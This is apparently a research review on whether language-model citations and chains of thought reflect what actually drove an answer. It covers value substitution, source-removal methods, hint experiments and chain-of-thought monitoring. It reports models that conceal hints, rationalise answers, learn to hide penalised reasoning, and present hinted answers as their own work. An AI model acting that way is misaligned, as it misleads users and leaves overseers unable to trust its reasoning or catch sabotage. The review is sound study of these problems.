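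### How the edit affects the result

The rates depend on how far the researchers move the date, which is 18 to 40 years in the table. With shifts of only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion one. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject evidence that dates the iPhone to 1967, so Abbas and colleagues describe the rate as a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest shifts the closest approximation to a test of provenance. The rate also depends on the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt and 12.6% with four.

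The first version of the experiment overestimated how often models answered from memory because it changed the text of the passages but not the titles. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text, and a model that read "2016" from the title would count as answering from memory. The researchers found the error when people who labelled a sample of answers by hand disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. After the researchers edited the titles and dropped questions that revealed the value, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Any experiment of this kind will overestimate reliance on memory if the model can still find the original fact in the material it is given.

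The 14-billion-parameter model often noticed the edit. When the passages dated the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, it gave the new value, stated the original one and objected to the source. Each of the other models did so in less than 1% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter model objected in 7.9% of cases even when the shift was only 2 to 5 years. The table counts answers with these objections as coming from the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. All six models are small by current standards. If more capable ones recognise edits more often, their behaviour in the experiment may differ from how they treat ordinary passages.

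A more basic limit is that the experiment only shows which source the model follows when its memory and the passages conflict, and usually they agree. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, and it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. This does not prove that it took the original answers from the passages, since its memory held the same values. The share of ordinary answers that come from memory could therefore be well above 8.2%. It could also be lower, since a model might take a date from a passage when the date looks right and fall back on memory when it looks wrong.

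### Removing a source

Researchers can also remove a source and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. The simplest version is leave-one-out, which removes one source at a time. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the score of source s as

score(s) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

where R is the response, Q is the question and C is the context. Scoring every source takes one run of the model per source, plus one with the full context, which is expensive for long documents.

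Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the scores from fewer runs. They treat each sentence in the context as a source, randomly drop each one with probability one half, and record how probable the original response is given the sentences that remain. After repeating this a few dozen times, they fit a linear model that predicts the probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter, and the remaining weights are the scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method works well when one passage clearly changes the answer. When they hid malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

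Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a whole citation instead of a single source. If E is the set of sentences that the model cites for a statement r, then

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Necessity is high if the statement becomes much less probable without the cited sentences. Sufficiency is high if the statement stays probable when the model sees nothing else. Adding the two cancels the terms for the full context and leaves

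reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

### Why removal can miss the origin

Suppose that documents 1 and 3 both state that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The invented figures below give the probability of the answer "Berlin" for a model that doesn't already know it and for one that does:

| Documents in the context | Model without the fact in memory | Model with the fact in memory |
|---|---|---|
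| All of them | 95% | 95% |
| All except document 1 | 94% | 95% |
| All except documents 1 and 3 | 5% | 93% |

The model without the fact in memory must have taken it from a document. Yet leave-one-out gives document 1 a score of only log(0.95/0.94), or 0.01, because document 3 still supplies the answer. Document 3 scores similarly low for the same reason. Removing both documents gives log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, which shows that the answer depends on the fact but doesn't show which document the model used.

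For the model that can name the capital from memory, even removing both documents gives a score of only 0.02, whether or not it copied the word from document 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasonably say that an answer from memory should receive no source, but low scores for every source do not prove that the answer came from memory. Removal measures how much difference a source makes, which is small if the model can reach the same answer another way.

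Redundant evidence is common. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, describe a report on an election survey in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The 92% figure appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in another chart and another sentence on page 34. In a sample of 154 questions about long documents, they found that 19.5% had at least one copy of a required fact outside the location that the benchmark treated as the evidence. After correcting for copies they had missed, they estimated the share at around 30%.

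Yuan and colleagues then covered the evidence for facts with known copies and asked four models the questions again. When they covered only the benchmark's location, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the answers, a test of one location would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. These figures are uncertain because each rests on 25 to 32 answers from a sample chosen to contain copies. ContextCite has the same problem. When a copy was present, it gave the original passage about a third of the score it gave to comparable facts stated only once. Yuan and colleagues also built a tool that finds copies automatically, and covering the ones it found closed 78% of the gap between the two tests for three of the models. They point out that even covering every copy cannot show which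 one the model read.

If removing a cited document changes little, the citation may still be faithful, because the model may have used the document and then found the same fact elsewhere once it was gone. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removes each retrieved document in turn and labels a cited document a "hallucinated citation" if its removal has a low effect on the answer and the other citations. The cutoff is normally the median effect among the documents for that question, so about half of them count as influential however small the effects are. Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge that a low effect doesn't prove that a document had no influence. They ran the removal test only on selected examples, because running it on all 7,405 questions would have taken about ten times as much computation.

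### Which signals separate memory from context

Abbas and colleagues used the labels from value substitution to compare ten ways of detecting claims from memory. They ran their own simplified versions of the published methods, so the comparison is between the quantities these methods measure, not the finished systems. The methods fall into four groups:

| What the method measures | Methods | Mean AUROC over six models |
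|---|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed number | Two measures of the change | 0.79 for both |
| How much the passages change the model's prediction over the whole sentence | Sentence likelihood, ConSens | 0.67, 0.70 |
| The effect of removing passages or showing them alone | Leave-one-out (two versions), necessity, sufficiency | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Support for the claim, or the balance between memory and passages | Entailment checker, TrustMargin | 0.51, 0.46 |

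They also ran the original ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It scored 0.507, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The best methods run the model with and without the passages, then compare the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens at the position where the number appears. If the model has already learned the number, the passages change its prediction little. Averaging over a whole sentence weakens this signal because the other dozen or so tokens carry no information about the number. In real use, no one would know in advance which number to check. When the researchers checked every number in the answer and kept the most suspicious result, the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

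Even the best signal mostly measures what the model knew before it saw the passages. Of the 220 claims for which the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original value unaided, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 for which it couldn't. Knowing a fact makes a model more likely to answer from memory, and a detector can use this. But when the researchers looked only at claims the model already knew, the AUROC fell to 0.651. A detector is most useful for these claims, since they include 29 of the 35 that came from memory. A detector of this kind would tend to flag "Berlin" because the model knows the capital of Germany, even if the model had copied the word from document 1.

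### When a warning is worth giving

A system could use such a detector to attach a warning to doubtful citations. A correct warning tells the reader that the answer may not have come from the cited source, while a wrong one casts doubt on a sound citation. Let b be the share of claims that receive a warning and p the detector's precision, which is the share of warnings that are correct. Let c be the harm of missing a claim from memory, relative to the harm of a wrong warning. Abbas and colleagues calculate the expected gain per claim as

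gain = b × (p × c − (1 − p)) = b × (p(1 + c) − 1)

Warnings are therefore worthwhile only if p > 1/(1 + c). If the two errors do equal harm, more than half of the warnings must be correct. The best precision on any of the six models was 45%, so every policy tested made the system less accurate about where its claims came from.

Claims from memory are hard to flag reliably, mainly because they are uncommon. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 82 come from memory, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.78 might catch 60% of those and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. It would then give 49 correct warnings and 184 wrong ones, a precision of 21%. If half of the claims came from memory, its precision would be 75%.

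The assumption of equal harm is debatable, because a wrong warning only leads the reader to check a good source, while a missed claim leaves a false impression. If a miss is three times as harmful, warnings reduce total harm once their precision exceeds 25%. Even then, they cut it by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter model, by 3% to 7% for two others, and not at all for the remaining three. The largest reduction, 46%, required misses to be five times as harmful and put warnings on 35% of claims, so many that readers might well learn to ignore them.

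For a few important claims, such as the dose of a drug, a system could run value substitution itself. This requires a second answer for each claim, but it would show directly whether the model follows the source when the source changes. The test also requires a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the answers in the main dataset had such a number, but only 16.5% and 21.8% did in two others, which consisted of long explanations and lists of names.

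### Why the entailment checker failed

The entailment checker in the comparison is the kind of classifier that most evaluations use to check support. Abbas and colleagues explain its chance-level score by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the checker approves. This explanation does not fit their own experiment, because after the substitution no passage agrees with the remembered number. The Seljuk answer gives 1037 but cites passages that contain 1866, so a sound checker should reject it.

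In their figures for the 7-billion-parameter model, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would therefore have achieved an AUROC of about 0.98, but the checker achieved 0.532 on the same passages. It even gave the claims from memory a higher average support score, 0.329 compared with 0.214. Three other checkers were no better on the retrieved passages as a whole.

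Entailment checkers have long had trouble with numbers. *UKP-Athene* (2018) reports a system that did not reject the claim that a resting heart beats 22 times a minute when the evidence gave 72, because it represented the two numbers too similarly. *EQUATE* (2019) describes a model that often answered "neutral" instead of "contradiction" after researchers changed the death toll in a sentence from 79 to 80. That second mistake would be harmless here, because a citation passes the check only if the passage supports the claim.

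Checkers can also miss real support, which may explain the low scores of claims that did follow the passages. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a checker found no support for the claim that the programming language Plankalkül "was not implemented until 1998". The checker had received a sentence saying that "it" was not implemented until then, but not the previous sentence, which made clear what "it" was. Another possible explanation is that checkers give higher scores to true statements, such as the correct date of the Seljuk Empire, whatever the passage says.

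Better checkers would probably catch many of these cases. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took true claims, replaced a number in each with a random one of the same length, and asked language models to judge the results against the evidence. Without example answers in the prompt, the models rejected 79% to 97% of the altered claims. When the false number was written in words, such as "fifty million" where the evidence had 5,000,000, they rejected only 56% to 86%.

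Checking for contradiction as well as support may also help. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) give the example of a claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. Their system correctly listed a passage reporting 40,625 cases as support and one reporting 40,627 as contradiction. They stress that such verdicts are only as reliable as the underlying checker. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker gave supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and contradicting ones 0.50, so it only partly separated the two. Checkers can also raise false alarms. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that they often report contradictions between a claim and a passage about something else.

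No checker of this kind can detect post-rationalisation when the source and the model's memory agree. If the passage gives 1037 and the model answers 1037, the checker receives the same claim and the same passage whether or not the model used the passage. Even a perfect checker would approve the citation, because the passage supports the claim in both cases. Abbas and colleagues are therefore right that checking support cannot establish where an answer came from, but their experiment mainly shows a weakness in the checkers they used.

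If a medical guideline changes its recommended dose and a model cites it but repeats the old dose from memory, a good checker would detect the mismatch. It would catch the model's reliance on memory once that became dangerous, but it could not have predicted the error while the model and the guideline still agreed.

### Training models to cite what they use

SelfCite's reward can also improve citations. For each statement, Chuang and colleagues sample ten possible citations and keep the one with the highest reward. They then train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, using 2,000 questions about long documents. On a benchmark of five long-document tasks, the average citation score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, to 77.9 with training alone and to 79.1 with both.

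They describe this as teaching the model contributive attribution, but the benchmark measures only whether the cited sentences support each statement, as judged by GPT-4o, which has no information about what the model used. ContextCite, which estimates influence directly, scored at most 68.9 on the same benchmark. The results therefore show that the reward leads to citations that better support the statements, but not whether those citations are more faithful.

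There is reason to doubt that it would do so reliably. In the Berlin example, suppose the model without the fact in memory gives the answer a probability of 94% when it sees either document 1 or document 3 alone. Citing only document 1 gets a reward of zero, because document 3 supports the answer just as well. Citing both gets 2.9, even if the model used only one. For the model that has the fact in memory, every possible citation gets close to zero, so the reward gives almost no guidance where post-rationalisation is most likely. In the comparison of ten methods, necessity and sufficiency were also weak at separating memory from context, with mean AUROCs of only 0.59 and 0.67.

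Several projects from 2026 also train models to cite better, but their rewards are less closely tied to the evidence the model used. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a system to answer questions from documents with text and images, and adds a reward for citations. This reward substantially raised citation precision on three datasets. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientific author cited in a given passage, as a proxy for one stage of faithful attribution. A model that succeeds at this is useful for finding references, but its success doesn't show where its own statements come from. Rewarding only correct answers has not detectably helped either, at least for the three search agents in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

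The evidence for choosing sources before writing has the same gap. *Attribute First, then Generate* reported mixed results on whether the cited sources support the text. Buchmann and Gurevych say such methods enforce a strict match between the evidence and the response, but did not test them because they need several extra model calls. Their benchmark scores how many of the necessary documents a model cites when its answer is correct. A model that answered from memory and then cited all the right documents would get full marks, as Buchmann and Gurevych intend.

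Researchers could test these methods directly by applying value substitution before and after training. A useful result would be a model that still gives the correct release date for the iPhone but stops citing passages that contradict it, or that reports the conflict openly, as the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did. A lower rate of claims from memory would not be enough, because a model could achieve that by repeating whatever its passages contain, including the false release date of 1967.

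## Hint experiments on chain-of-thought

When a model writes a chain of thought, it selects which facts from the question to mention. Those facts may all be true and relevant, but the one that determined the answer may be missing. Researchers can test a citation by editing the source and checking whether the answer changes to match. A chain of thought has no source to edit, so they edit the question instead. They add a hint that should sway the answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

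### One clue, two readings

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023, and their most troubling results came from questions about social bias. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reproduce one example in *AI Deception*. A Black man and a White woman each approach someone sitting under a tree. One fidgets with their pockets, the other asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. The options include "Can't answer", which is the sensible choice because neither behaviour proves much.

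GPT-3.5 received two versions of the story, with the man's and woman's behaviours swapped. When the Black man asked about prices, it reasoned that he might want to buy something and that the fidgeting woman might be hiding something. When he fidgeted, it reasoned that he could be looking for money or drugs, and that the woman asking about prices probably wanted to buy something else. It chose the man both times and never gave race as a reason.

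Each chain looks like an honest weighing of the evidence, and the details it cites are in the story. A reader can see the bias only by comparing the two chains, which is impossible with a single answer. Searching the reasoning for prejudiced statements is a poor substitute. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6.

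Turpin and colleagues also gave models example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and gave other reasons for their choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

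### The hint test

Later researchers turned this into a standard procedure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows a version that Yanda Chen and colleagues used in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
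4. Count how many of the remaining chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases. The disclosure rate is 25%. The calculation excludes the other 800 answers because nothing suggests that the hint affected them.

The third step is meant to guarantee that the hint changed the answer, but a model that is unsure may switch to the hinted option by chance. Its chain of thought would then be right to leave the hint out. The planting test for citations had the same weakness until researchers added a control.

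Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Later papers often quote the result loosely. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put it at less than 20%, which cannot be the overall rate for either model. Older kinds of model seem to disclose hints less often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found a disclosure rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason this way.

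Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters active for each token explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain the increase. The model may also have changed between the studies, and the judge may have been more lenient.

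### What counts as a mention

The results depend heavily on how disclosure is judged. Young classified every case in two ways. In the main analysis, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to a professor, and counted any match as disclosure. A panel of three models then judged only the remaining cases.

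| What the hint tells the model | Cases | Disclosed, main judge | Disclosed, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question list this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
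| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models therefore failed to disclose the professor's influence in either 3% or 46% of cases, depending on the method. Most of the difference presumably comes from chains that mention the professor but then claim to reach the same answer independently. A reader of such a chain at least knows that the hint existed and can discount the independent argument. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) separates these chains from those that openly rely on the hint and those that never mention it. It also describes chains that reason accurately towards the right answer but then give the biased one, which a careful reader could catch without knowing about the bias.

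A simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't see the hint acknowledged.

Length is not a useful warning sign that a chain of thought omits the hint. Chen and colleagues found that chains omitting the hint were longer than those disclosing it. Chua and Evans found the opposite, with the non-disclosing response shorter in 69% to 82% of comparisons. If Chua and Evans's result holds generally, developers who reward short reasoning would also be rewarding omission.

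### Contradictions without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour on ordinary questions. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", comparing facts such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. They removed ambiguous pairs, so answering Yes to both or No to both was a contradiction.

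One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered No. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered No. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. In other pairs, models changed the facts between questions, for instance by giving the same film two release dates.

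The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions, the model leaned towards Yes or No across all questions of that type, and it did worse on the version whose correct answer went against that tendency. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5% were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

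These rates are compatible with the 25% disclosure rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the two tests measure different things. The hint test starts from cases in which an outside influence has already changed the answer, and measures how often the model discloses that influence. The paired questions measure how often a model's own leaning is strong enough to produce a contradiction. A model could rarely have leanings that strong and still never disclose them.

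A contradiction does not prove that the answer came first, because the order of the names might affect which facts the model recalls, and faithful reasoning from different facts could lead to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think rationalisation is more likely because the changes consistently favour the same answer, and because probes partly detected the leaning in the model's activations before it began to reason. More reasoning did not always help. When they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, it sometimes invented grounds for a Yes or No where it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

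### Whether the text affects the answer

Another family of tests edits the chain of thought itself. If the answer stays the same whatever the text says, the text probably did not produce it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four kinds of edit on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- Early answering cuts the chain off partway and asks for the answer immediately.
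- Adding mistakes puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing rewords the chain, in case the exact wording carries a hidden code.
- Filler replaces the chain with rows of dots, in case the model only needs more time to compute.

One question stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so it was using what it had written. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and filler text did not improve it.

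On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions directly, so it needed the reasoning less.

Jia and Mu examined this effect of difficulty more closely. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, were as follows:

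| Questions | Normal accuracy | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers used wrong numbers for the mathematics questions and misleading sentences for the others, so the type of error could have explained the difference. When they also put wrong numbers into difficult arithmetic problems, the model followed those numbers 64.5% of the time.

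When the model reached the right answer anyway, it is less clear whether it ignored the error silently, which would make the text unfaithful, or corrected it openly, which would not. The share of cases classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judging model's instructions, although two human annotators' judgments best matched the results from the instructions that produced the highest figure.

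A model may have used a step in its chain of thought even if deleting that step leaves its answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same conclusion by several internal routes. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model will still answer 12, perhaps by a route it would not otherwise have needed. Duplicate documents cause the same problem when researchers remove a cited source, because the model can still get the information from another copy.

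### Hints that have to be worked out

If models depend on their written reasoning only when a task is hard, they may be able to follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but not a complicated one. Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and found support for it in Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026).

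The simple hint placed a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. The complex hint gave an arithmetic rule that the model had to work out to find the favoured option. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could normally answer. The researchers measured how often each model followed the hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint. The subtraction accounts for chance switches, which the basic test ignores.

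With simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, but it received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often and almost always disclosed them. How often a model followed simple hints did not predict how often it concealed them. GPT-5.5 had the highest concealment rate but followed the hints only moderately often, and Gemini 3 Flash, which followed them most often, had an average concealment rate.

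Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to follow complex hints silently or were less willing to follow them once they had to reason about them. Either explanation would be good news for someone monitoring today's models, but the first depends on a limit on ability, which can change as models improve. The researchers also measured how much written reasoning helped each model work out various hints. Most models relied on it heavily for hints that required multiplying large numbers, but it improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by no more than 12 percentage points. A hint that forces one model to reason openly may therefore be easy for another to follow silently.

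The need to work out a hint in writing did not fully explain why models disclosed it, either. Even when models could work out a complex hint without writing anything, they followed it silently at most 30% of the time. They seem to reason openly out of habit, which training could change. In a smaller experiment on successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its training stages, the version trained on example responses often found the right answer, identified the conflict with the hint and described following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, the model followed hints less often but concealed them more. It tended to construct a new derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own insight.

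### Finding the unfaithful chain

The experiments so far compare several runs of a model, but a reader usually has one chain of thought and wants to know whether to trust it. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested automatic methods for this on *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of chains that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One method removes each step in turn and measures how the probability of the answer a changes:

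score = average over all steps i of |P(a | full chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

A high score should mean that the answer depends on the stated steps, and so that the chain is faithful. The table gives the AUROC for this score and for GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge, on 633 chains:

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
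| Language model as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The step-removal score does worse than guessing, because chains that people labelled unfaithful scored higher than those they labelled faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while a rationalisation built around one answer fails without it.

For wrong answers, none of the automatic measures was detectably better than chance, and only the judge retained some ability to identify unfaithful chains. This gap is serious because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Overall scores also overstate how well detectors identify unfaithfulness, since a detector can score well just by recognising wrong answers. Knowing only whether the answer was wrong gives an AUROC of 0.70.

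The human labels may be unreliable. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot grade faithfulness by inspection, so the annotators may have marked down chains that were merely unconvincing. A language model that also judged chains by how convincing they seemed would then agree with the annotators without detecting faithfulness. The result for step removal is more reliable because the score also ran opposite to the labels on a separate set of chains, where the labels came from a hint experiment instead of human judgement.

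Individual steps can be equally misleading. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compare two sentences from a model's solution to a geometry problem. The first is about a possible error in the set-up, and the second is about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. They look equally important, but the first had no effect on the probability of the model's eventual answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

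They measured each step's influence by having the model finish the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then comparing how often it reached the same answer. Language models that read the text identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score the measurements allowed. Training a model for the task helped considerably with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only a little with correct ones.

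However, the method finds steps where the outcome was uncertain, so it can miss steps the model needed to reach its answer. If a model always multiplies correctly, for example, the final answer is just as probable before it writes out the multiplication as afterwards, even if it could not reach the answer without writing it out.

### Explanation or monitor

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation unless someone has checked it by other means. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

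Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short chain of thought can't report everything that happens in a large network, so it may omit the hint and still describe part of the process accurately.

They first had models answer the same hinted question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint and 16 chains, this chance was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. For hints in tags or visual markings, extra chains hardly raised the chance for these models. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because different rates of disclosure alone can produce both patterns. If a model almost never mentions a hint, extra chains hardly help. A model that mentions a hint at random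 in one chain out of ten will mention it at least once in 16 chains 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), but a reader who sees only one chain still has a 90% chance of not learning about the hint.

Their second argument is stronger. Let x be the original question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

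direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is measured by attaching the chain written under the hint to the question without the hint. For the professor hint, attaching the chain made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models and on all three question sets, even when the chain did not mention the professor. The chain therefore influenced the answer and did not merely justify one already chosen.

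A chain that argues persuasively for (C) will make (C) more likely, whatever led the model to argue for it, so the text can influence the answer without explaining it. The reader sees the arguments for (C) but not why the model chose them and left out the ones for (B). If the professor had favoured (B), the reader might have seen an equally persuasive case for (B). The explanation in the troponin example had the same omission, since it showed the heart images but not the test result that made them relevant.

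The two sides disagree less about monitoring than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also recommend that developers continue to monitor chains of thought, and monitoring requires less than explaining a decision does. Explaining why a model refused a loan requires the actual reason in that case, while catching sabotage requires only some sign of it before the damage occurs. Sabotage that takes planning is more likely to leave such a sign in the chain of thought. The results on complex hints support this argument, but those on simple hints show its limit, since a harmful act that takes no planning could leave no trace there.

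Jia and Mu are more pessimistic about monitoring. They argue that models ignore their written reasoning on easy tasks, and that on hard ones errors spread before a monitor can intervene. The second claim is less convincing, because an error that the model follows appears in the text, and a system can delay an action until a monitor has read that text, though the delay doesn't help if the monitor fails to recognise the error.

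Monitoring also depends on the text staying readable. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) summarises four threats that Korbak and colleagues identified in 2025. Training that rewards only results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in ordinary language. Training on the reasoning can lead the model to hide what the developers penalise, as Baker and colleagues observed in 2025. Training on the final answers can have a similar effect, because the same network produces both the answers and the reasoning. Some newer designs reason without producing text.

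### Omission and intent

A chain of thought that omits the hint leaves out something that probably changed the answer, but the omission does not show that the model had identified the hint as the cause and decided to conceal it. The hint may have made one option seem more plausible without the model representing the source of that impression, much as people are often unaware of what has influenced them. The model may also have learned from its training data that solutions to exam questions discuss the subject matter and not the tags around the question.

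The pattern of disclosure gives some evidence against deliberate concealment. A model concealing misconduct should disclose answers obtained by unauthorised access least often, but the models in Young's experiment disclosed them most often. The hint's wording may partly explain this, because it explicitly told the model to use the information. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. However, when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That could be concealment, or it could be a shortcut that the training rewarded and that required no reasoning.

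Park and colleagues count unfaithful reasoning as a form of deception, because their definition requires only that a system systematically produces false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. They acknowledge that others may object that the system does this unknowingly. Under the narrower definition used here, the OLMo-3 result comes closest to deception. Preference training seems to have strengthened the model's tendency to present a hinted answer as its own work, but a model can have that tendency without planning to mislead anyone.

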